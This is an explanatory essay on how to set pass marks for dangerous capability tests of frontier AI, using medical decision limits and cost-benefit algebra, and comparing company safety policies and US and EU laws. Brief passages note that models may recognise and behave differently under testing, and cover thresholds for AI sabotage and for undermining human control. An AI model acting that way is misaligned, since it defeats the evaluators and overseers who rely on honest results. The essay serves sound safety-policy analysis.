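# Setting Decision Thresholds for Dangerous Capability Evaluations Without Established Baselines

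## What a capability threshold decides and how medicine sets limits

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's control systems or producing a pathogen. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models run these tests before release and sometimes during training. They use the results to decide whether to release a model as it is, add stronger safeguards first, or withhold it. That decision depends on a threshold for the results, and most of these abilities have no established baseline for setting one.

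Clinicians face a similar problem when they decide which blood test results call for action. Laboratory medicine has long separated limits that describe a population from limits that depend on what happens to patients. Dangerous capability evaluation for AI is much newer. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, made the case for testing. It distinguished dangerous capability evaluations from "alignment evaluations", which look at whether a model tends to use its abilities for harm. Capability thresholds concern only what a model can do.

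### From a harm to an action

As a harmless example, suppose a newspaper prints a weekly cryptic crossword and pays a prize for the first correct grid. An AI developer worries that its new model will let people who cannot solve cryptic clues win the prize.

The chain starts with that harm. The next step is a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone judges acceptable. For example, the newspaper might accept one extra stolen prize a year. Older industries state such limits as numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation standard, under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. It also cites the British nuclear standard, under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year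 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

To turn a limit on stolen prizes into something to look for in a model, the developer needs a risk model, which maps the pathways from abilities to harm. The simplest version multiplies the number of readers who would try to cheat by their chance of success and by the size of the prize. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product for cyberattacks. Suppose the developer estimates from its risk model that losses will pass one prize a year once a complete beginner can finish a prize grid in an evening with the model's help. That level of ability is the capability threshold, the point at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Capability thresholds are usually stated in words.

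"With the model's help" implies a comparison with what people could do without it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines capability thresholds relative to existing tools, and beginners already have dictionaries, search engines and last year's chatbots. The situation used for comparison is called the baseline. A model's uplift is the increase in people's success that it causes, and its marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available models and tools already pose. The choice of baseline can determine the result before the evaluation is run. The new model may look like a large improvement over a dictionary but almost no improvement over last year's chatbot, even though cheats take the same prizes in both cases.

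To test the model, the developer gives it fifty old clues and treats 35 correct answers, the cut-off score, as the sign that it has reached the capability threshold. The clues are a proxy for a beginner's finished grid. The developer could recruit beginners and watch them do crosswords, but it cannot do the same with weapons. The Google DeepMind paper gives the example of an amateur building a bioweapon. Nobody can run that test, but one can check whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cautions that performance on such proxy tasks does not always predict real-world outcomes. Someone therefore has to show that a score of 35 corresponds to a finished grid, and showing this is a large part of the difficulty with thresholds.

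The score also depends on how hard the developer tries to bring out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. If the model solves 28 clues when asked plainly and 38 with a dictionary and time to reason, 38 is closer to what a determined cheat would get. On one cybersecurity benchmark cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, tools and step-by-step reasoning raised performance up to 20-fold. The paper leaves open how much elicitation is enough, since there is always some further way to improve a score.

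Because scores vary, the developer may decide to act at 30 clues instead of 35. This gap is a guard band, a margin for measurement error between the limit that matters and the stricter limit that the tester applies. Developers also keep safety buffers because they cannot test constantly, and a model in training might pass the threshold between two tests.

The last step is the action the developer takes, such as blocking requests to solve clues or holding the release until it can block them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such arrangements "if-then commitments", in which reaching a predefined capability triggers a specific response. It also reports that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a crossed threshold. A cut-off can therefore mark the point where a developer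 can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous, which may come well before anyone has shown that it is.

The risk threshold is closest to what people care about, but risk estimates for AI are still unreliable. The cut-off score is easy to read, though only indirectly related to harm. As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds have become the most common type. It is more doubtful that companies use risk thresholds to help set them. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly seemed to consider whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that was. Two years later, Anterola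 and colleagues still described company thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) want experts to debate the threshold while they design the test, so that they can agree on whether a given result exceeds it. If a developer waits until after the test to set the threshold, has seen 36 correct clues and has already scheduled a launch, it has an incentive to choose 40.

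### Two ways to be wrong

If the newspaper could learn the truth about every model, it would find that some score above 35 but are no use to a beginner (false positives), and that others score below 35 but still win prizes for people who cannot solve a clue (false negatives). The test's sensitivity is the share of truly capable models that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it clears. Lowering the cut-off to 25 catches more of the capable models but also flags more of the harmless ones.

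Gekker and colleagues describe the consequences of each error. Missing a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious risk. A test that is too strict holds back useful models, and it can also make people lose trust and discount a warning about a real danger.

How likely a positive result is to be correct also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among those tested. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer, so even though mammograms have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 7% of women who test positive once have it. Nobody knows the base rate for dangerous capabilities, and it presumably rises with each generation of models.

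### Reference intervals and decision limits

A reference interval is the range, usually the central 95%, of results in a defined reference population, most often healthy people. A 95% interval excludes one unaffected person in twenty by construction (Ceriotti and Henny, 2008, *Are my Laboratory Results Normal?*). The more tests a clinician orders, the more likely at least one result is to be abnormal (Timbrell, 2024, *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*). A decision limit, by contrast, is a test value at which clinicians act because outcomes, or the balance of harms and benefits, change there.

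A medical limit can be lower than the typical value in a population. *Portuguese Lipid Study (e_LIPID)* (Chora, Alves et al., 2024) used blood samples from 1,688 adults to estimate a national median of 123 milligrams per decilitre for LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries. Medical societies recommend less than 116 for people at low or moderate risk, so the median Portuguese adult is above that limit. About two-thirds of adults either had LDL of 116 or more or were taking statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs.

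An LDL cholesterol level of 123 mg/dL calls for treatment in someone at high risk of a first heart attack or stroke. The US guideline of March 2026 sets a goal below 70 for such people, below 100 for those at borderline or intermediate risk, and below 55 for those who already have artery disease and face a very high risk of further events, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026). In survey data summarised in the College's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* (2026), 83% of high-risk adults without known artery disease were above their goal.

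The limit can be below the median because it is based on health outcomes. Chora and colleagues cite trial evidence that each reduction of 39 milligrams per decilitre lowers the risk of major cardiovascular events by 21%. The reason for having a limit is firmer than the choice of an exact figure. In the United States, the *Report of the National Cholesterol Education Program Expert Panel* (1988) called total cholesterol below 200 desirable. European guidelines later settled on about 190, which is a round 5 in the units European laboratories use. Ceriotti and Henny say that such figures are often chosen partly because they are easy to remember.

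Treatment decisions can also depend on more than the number. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), the guideline recommends treatment for some groups, including adults aged 40 to 75 with diabetes, whatever their LDL. One scale can also have several limits. In Ceriotti and Henny's figures for haemoglobin in men, the lower end of the reference interval is 14 grams per decilitre, the limit for anaemia is 13, and the limit for a blood transfusion is 7. A developer could likewise order more tests at 30 clues and block the model at 35.

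Now suppose that most chatbots on the market solve between 20 and 40 of the fifty clues. A new model that solves 38 would pass a test based on a reference interval. But if beginners start winning prizes at 35, that result is not reassuring, because part of the market is already above the decision limit.

### How far the comparison carries

Medicine can set limits because it has resources that AI testing mostly lacks, including a large number of comparable individuals. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Nationwide Multicenter Reference Interval Study for 28 Common Biochemical Analytes in China*, recruited 3,148 apparently healthy people in six cities, excluding anyone with conditions such as recent surgery or high blood pressure. They measured the samples in two central laboratories and checked both against a panel of 40 reference sera, so that results from Beijing and Chongqing would be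 comparable. Comparing results this way requires a standard test and a quantity that stays stable between measurements. Anterola and colleagues find that AI companies often rely on internal proprietary tests, which outsiders cannot readily check.

Observed outcomes are the scarcest evidence for setting a threshold. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* stresses that a limit for diagnosing a disease requires data from people who have it, which healthy volunteers cannot provide. The AI equivalent would be data from models that had already helped cause catastrophes, and nobody wants such cases to exist. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about aviation, where regulators can set limits using empirical data and well-understood failure modes. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was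 insufficient to support one.

In practice, though, many medical decision limits are historical or rest on expert consensus, and laboratories still measure the same substance by methods that give different results (Gounden and Moodley, *What's in a number*, 2025). The American Diabetes Association and the World Health Organization set different upper limits for normal fasting glucose. In 1975 the pathologist F. William Sunderman listed what a proper decision limit requires, including the test's sensitivity and specificity, the prevalence of the disease and the consequences of each type of error. In 2008 Ceriotti and Henny found that few limits met these requirements. Medicine is still a useful guide to the evidence a limit needs, even though that evidence often isn't gathered.

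The comparison is weaker still because, unlike patients, frontier models are few and closely related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same mistakes, more so when they share a developer or base architecture, and more so as they become more accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a lower correlation, 0.42, between frontier models from different providers on a task of judging answers, and 0.07 between frontier models and openly downloadable ones. None of these studies looked at dangerous capabilities, so the figures may not carry over. Still, ten frontier models probably provide much less information than ten unrelated patients.

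Models also change as they gain new tools and further training, and test results depend on how the questions are asked. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scores for safe behaviour can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. It reports that the gap for capabilities can run in the other direction.

A patient's LDL cholesterol does not fall because the blood is being tested, but an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a measurement on Anthropic's Claude in which internal signs consistent with recognising a test appeared in about 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations whose users had opted in. Recognising a test does not necessarily mean underperforming on it, but testers cannot assume that a model's results are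 unaffected by the testing.

### What a threshold can rest on

A developer could defend the figure of 35 clues with several kinds of evidence. They could use decision theory to weigh the harm of a stolen prize against the harm of blocking honest users, given how likely the model is to be capable. Population data would show how other models, or human solvers, score on the same clues. For outcome follow-up, the developer would count the prizes that cheats took after earlier releases and check what those models had scored. In a controlled trial, they would give the model to a random half of a group of beginners and compare the two halves' finished grids.

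Measurement studies would show how much the score changes with a new set of clues or a better prompt. Expert judgement would come from crossword setters and perhaps from a reformed cheat. The easiest kind of evidence to gather is a comparison with peers, covering what rival models can already do and where rival companies have set their thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds this kind of comparison in most frontier safety frameworks, and warns that measuring each new model against earlier AI systems can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

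## What current policies and laws set as thresholds

Frontier developers publish their capability thresholds in safety policies, which they write themselves and revise often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and is the ninth version in under three years. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated April 17, but Google may have revised it since. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still tests a model against the same kinds of capability levels as the framework, but groups some of them under "Loss of Control", a heading that version 3.1 does not use.

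OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out in April 2025, though most of the framework dates from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's August 18, 2026 statement that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify a new model. No replacement seems to have followed, so version 2 is the version to use.

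### Weapons and cyberattacks

OpenAI sets two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. In biology and chemistry, High means giving a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle on connected laboratory equipment without a human.

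Anthropic also separates known weapons from new ones. Its threshold for known weapons is a model that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Its threshold for new weapons is a model that a well-funded team could use instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there are hundreds) to make a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that such harm will not become significantly more likely, but it stops short of committing to meet that standard no matter what its competitors do.

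Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that help "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 the company added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would be significant but not severe.

The companies measure this help against different baselines. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and for known weapons it names no baseline. Fixing the baseline in the past prevents a new model from looking harmless just because a strong rival is already available. But the date still matters, because if the chatbots of 2023 already helped a specialist team somewhat,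 the same model will show less uplift on Anthropic's comparison than on Google DeepMind's.

None of these definitions specifies how large the uplift must be. If a trial found that a model raised novices' success at a laboratory task from 10% to 15%, nobody could tell from the three policies whether that was "significant" or "meaningful" help.

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are easier to test because they describe actions a tester can observe. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches Critical if it finds and exploits previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it devises and carries out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Testers could still disagree about what counts as "many"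 or "reasonably". Google DeepMind's cyber level again refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, so a test result can't show whether a model has reached it without a risk estimate. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind also has an exploratory level for manipulation, covering models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

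### AI research and loss of control

The companies come closest to giving numbers when they describe AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic's threshold is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

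Anthropic's definition of the doubling requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant AI contributions, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without them. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency in using it, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026.

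A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind has one level for a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost, and another for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

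A doubling of the pace of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed criterion, which is a fivefold acceleration. Both companies would judge the pace partly from their own internal records. OpenAI calls its speed criterion a lagging indicator because a measured change of pace can only confirm that an acceleration has already started.

Anthropic's remaining threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act autonomously and by subterfuge. The concern is that such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model could cross this threshold without improving if a company gave it more access. Google DeepMind's tracked level for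 "stealth and situational awareness" applies once the company cannot rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control.

The table compares the thresholds. The last column is inferred from their wording, since the companies seldom tie a threshold to a particular test.

| Threshold | Harm named | Baseline named | Number given | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Catastrophic damage | None | None | Trials or proxy tests with people who have basic technical training |
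| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Events at least as bad as COVID-19 | AI models of 2023 | None for uplift | Expert judgement that the model can replace a leading specialist |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe | None | None | Sabotage tests and records of the model's access |
| Anthropic: automated research | Threats to international security and the balance of power | Progress without significant AI contributions | Doubled progress, or replacement of researchers within five times the cost | Capability trends, staffing and cost records |
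| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | More frequent attacks by non-state actors | Tools of 2021 | None | Trials or proxy tests with novices |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | Possibly millions of deaths | None | None for ability | Tests with experts, or a fully automated laboratory run |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | A greater volume of cyberattacks | Existing bottlenecks | None | Automated attacks on realistic targets |
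| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Catastrophe from attacks on military or industrial systems | None | None | Working exploits against hardened systems |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | Early acceleration of AI research | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | None | Productivity studies of its own staff |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | Risks growing faster than oversight | Progress in 2024 | One-fifth of the time | Dates and scores of successive models |
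| Google DeepMind: weapons, critical | Severe harm | No generative AI | None | Uplift in set scenarios, plus a risk model |
| Google DeepMind: weapons, tracked | Significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | None | Uplift in set scenarios, plus a risk model |
| Google DeepMind: cyber, critical | Severe harm | No generative AI | None | Attack tests, plus a risk model |
| Google DeepMind: manipulation, critical | Severe harm | No generative AI | None | Persuasion experiments, plus a risk model |
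| Google DeepMind: research acceleration, critical | Severe misuse, misalignment and structural risks | Historical rates of progress | None | Capability trends |
| Google DeepMind: research automation, critical | Severe misuse, misalignment and structural risks | Google's own research teams | None ("approximately comparable" cost) | Whole projects done without researchers |
| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Loss of human control | None | None | Tests that fail to rule it out |

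### Other developers

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies: the three above, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sets passages from the policies side by side and sorts them by component, such as capability thresholds, the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and the conditions for halting development. It finds that developers have largely converged on a common structure. This method cannot show whether any threshold is in the right place, and the comparison used versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies that both companies have since replaced.

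Some of the smaller policies contain cut-off scores. In its framework of August 2025, xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised in 2024 to begin full dangerous capability testing once a model passed 50% on a public programming benchmark. Outsiders can check figures like these, but xAI's measure how a model behaves rather than what it could do if someone removed its safeguards, and a programming score is a very indirect measure of any particular harm. In 2025, Meta instead started from catastrophic outcomes and asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. This test is closer to the harm but much harder to measure.

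### How laws define severe harm

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as one example, and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

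California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a much lower bar. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of several listed ways, such as through a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. Large developers choose their own thresholds for such risks, but they must publish a framework explaining how they define and assess those thresholds, and then follow it.

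OpenAI therefore uses two definitions of severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with the new laws, uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe harm under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall well short of the older definition in the *Preparedness Framework*.

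New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

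The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets no casualty figure but requires more of developers in deciding which risks to accept. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, based on model capabilities, for each of four dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. At least one tier must be above any the model has already reached. Signatories must also justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

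In response, OpenAI set out three tiers each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers repeat its High and Critical levels almost word for word. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable, but the middle one depends on "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which OpenAI does not quantify. It has no comparable tiers for manipulation, which it thinks developers can handle better by monitoring models after release.

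A risk threshold combines a severity and a probability, and these laws set at most the severity. Aviation rules specify how rare catastrophic failures must be, but SB 53 sets no such limit for incidents with more than 50 casualties, and the European code gives no probability either, so someone at the company has to decide what probability is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision, and the company publishes its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. Google DeepMind treats any model below all its capability levels as acceptable, and an internal governance body judges the rest. One outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

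### A score for the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) tried to measure how far company policies fall short of practice in older safety-critical industries. It set 65 criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and scored twelve companies' frameworks against them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

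Defining a risk tolerance, or risk threshold, was among the companies' weakest points. Almost none stated one in numbers, and they generally did not name the capability at which they would pause development.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a firm could raise its score by publishing a probability that nobody there believed. Koessler and colleagues also had good reason to call risk estimates for AI unreliable. Even so, a stated number would let outsiders see when a company changed how much risk it accepts, whereas a company that uses words like "acceptable" can become more tolerant of risk without editing its policy.

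### Whether to fix the tests in advance

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on evaluations it specified in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too conservative compared with the level that matters. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical to have the board approve them in advance. In the current version, Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

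Anthropic's record partly supports this argument. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models with an early ability to replicate autonomously, but a year later the company concluded that the abilities it had described did not call for them. The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold. Looking back on that first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. If the company had kept to those rules, it would have acted on a wrong threshold and reported a margin it could not reliably measure.

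SaferAI, a non-profit that rates company policies, called the 2024 revision a step backwards. It objected that Anthropic was replacing precise commitments with qualitative ones, which would be harder for outsiders to hold it to. Gekker and colleagues' advice to set the threshold while designing the test supports this objection. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold at the time for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company also concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and proposes that third parties judge the arguments. For now, its policy requires a full external review when a report covers a model past the automated AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term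 Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can also request an external review, which may be private.

Anthropic's reasons justify changing the tests often, but not waiting for the results before deciding what would count as a bad one. A developer can write new tests for every model and still set the pass mark before scoring them. OpenAI sets performance levels for its proxy tests beforehand, then weighs the scores alongside expert testing and other evidence. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels, but when a model reaches one, the company may move the alert threshold if it judges the real danger to be distant. That may sometimes be correct, but a developer under pressure to launch would also want to do it.

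## How costs and base rates determine a threshold

A developer can calculate a pass mark before scoring a test if it is willing to estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The method comes from medicine. In the 1970s, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer used a few lines of algebra to work out how sure a doctor should be of a diagnosis before treating it.

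### The treatment threshold

A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill can make two mistakes. Treating a healthy patient causes needless harm and expense, a cost C. Leaving a sick patient untreated gives up the benefit of treatment, B. If the probability of illness is p, treating carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and not treating carries an expected loss of p × B. The doctor should treat when the second loss is larger:

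p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

In the crossword example, suppose the newspaper would lose 20 prizes a year to theft if the model can really help beginners. Blocking all requests to solve clues would prevent those thefts but annoy honest solvers, which the developer considers as bad as losing one prize. Blocking therefore has a net benefit of 19 prizes if the model is capable and a net loss of one prize if it is harmless. The developer should block these requests if it thinks the probability that the model is capable is above 1 / (19 + 1), or 5%.

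B is the benefit of acting, which may be much smaller than the harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the difference between a sick patient's outcome with treatment and without. If blocking stopped only half of the thefts, B would fall to 9 and the threshold would rise to 10%. Each action also has its own threshold. A limit of a few clues a day might stop all the thefts with a tenth of the annoyance, in which case the developer should impose it once the probability reaches 0.5%.

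When unnecessary action has little downside, the threshold falls close to zero. *Predictive Modeling for Diagnostic Tests with High Specificity, but Low Sensitivity* worked out when to test patients for Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear. If a useful result was worth three times the cost of the test, the best threshold was a probability of about 35%. At ten times the cost, the best policy was to test almost everyone. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* says it is reasonable to treat everybody when an effective treatment costs almost nothing. OpenAI acted on a similarly low threshold in 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company treated GPT-5 as having reached the High level for biology, while saying that the company lacked "definitive evidence" of this.

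Doctors have not used the formula much. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that it tends to give thresholds implausibly far from the ones doctors act on, and they attribute part of the gap to double counting. For a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another, if the "disease" is defined as the next clot, the chance of a clot enters the formula once as p and again inside B, because the drug's benefit is preventing clots. They recommend treating the patient's predisposition as certain and asking whether the risk of another clot exceeds the harm of the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. If the drug causes a bleed as serious as a clot in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, the threshold is 2.5%.

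A developer can make the same mistake by counting the chance of misuse twice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability and, if it does, a 10% chance that somebody uses it to cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 2%. If the developer defines a dangerous model as one that will cause a disaster, it should set p at 2% and count the whole disaster in B. If it also discounts B by the 10% chance of misuse, it underestimates the danger tenfold. It is safer to define a dangerous model as one that has the ability, set p at 20%, and discount B by the chance of misuse.

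### From a probability to a cut-off score

A test result changes the probability that a model is dangerous, and the change is easiest to calculate using odds. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard rule that the odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. For a dangerous capability test, the likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more often dangerous models get that score than harmless ones do.

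In odds, the treatment threshold is C / B, so the 5% threshold is 1 to 19. Putting the two together, the developer should act on any score for which

likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p × C / B

where p is now the probability before the test. In words, the likelihood ratio must exceed the odds against the condition times the cost ratio. The best cut-off is the score at which the two sides are equal.

Suppose that harmless models solve 20 of the fifty clues on average and capable ones solve 36, with scores in each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. A score of 28, halfway between, is equally likely from either kind of model. Every four clues above that multiply the likelihood ratio by about 2.7. The cut-off then depends heavily on how common capable models are:

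| Share of models that are capable | Likelihood ratio needed | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 × 1/19 = 5.2 | About 35 clues |
| 10% | 9 × 1/19 = 0.47 | About 25 clues |
| 50% | 1 × 1/19 = 0.05 | About 16 clues |

The test and the harm are the same in all these rows. At a base rate of 1%, the best cut-off misses more than 40% of capable models, and at 50%, the best cut-off flags about two-thirds of harmless ones. Both cut-offs would look bad from their error rates alone, but each gives the lowest expected loss for its base rate.

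The formula also explains Sunderman's requirements for a decision limit, which cover all of its inputs. Ceriotti and Henny named only two tests with limits set this way, troponin for heart damage and the liver enzyme ALT, and mentioned "few others".

A high rate of false alarms isn't always a reason to raise the cut-off. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) reports how a prediction model performed on 2014 health data. The figures imply that the outcome affected about one person in 200. The model had a specificity of 98.9%, but only 19.7% of the people it flagged went on to have the outcome. That was still above the 5% threshold for acting, so acting on the flags did more good than ignoring them. Acting on everybody would have been much worse than doing nothing.

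### Why a fixed cut-off weakens

Many evaluations end in a pass or a fail. Suppose one has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 5%.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. The test flags 80 of them and passes the other 20, along with 810 of the 900 harmless models. Of the 830 models that pass, 2.4% are dangerous, so the developer can accept a pass. Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 are dangerous. The same test passes 100 of them and 450 harmless models, so 18% of the models that pass are dangerous, which is well outside the developer's tolerance. A pass stops being acceptable when the base rate rises above about 19%.

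To make a pass acceptable again at a base rate of 50%, the developer would need to miss fewer than 5% of dangerous models instead of 20%, without flagging more harmless ones. A better test could achieve this. Lowering the cut-off on the old test would also catch more dangerous models, but it would flag more harmless ones.

Base rates can rise within months. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. Four models released between August 2024 and February 2026 never completed it. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which completed it in six of ten. A developer's prior based on the four earlier models would have been badly out of date within two months.

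The calculation assumes that the test's error rates stay the same. They may fall if later models are so far past the danger level that they are hard to miss, or rise if models behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer that keeps its old cut-off is relying on the error rates falling, and it ought to have evidence that they will.

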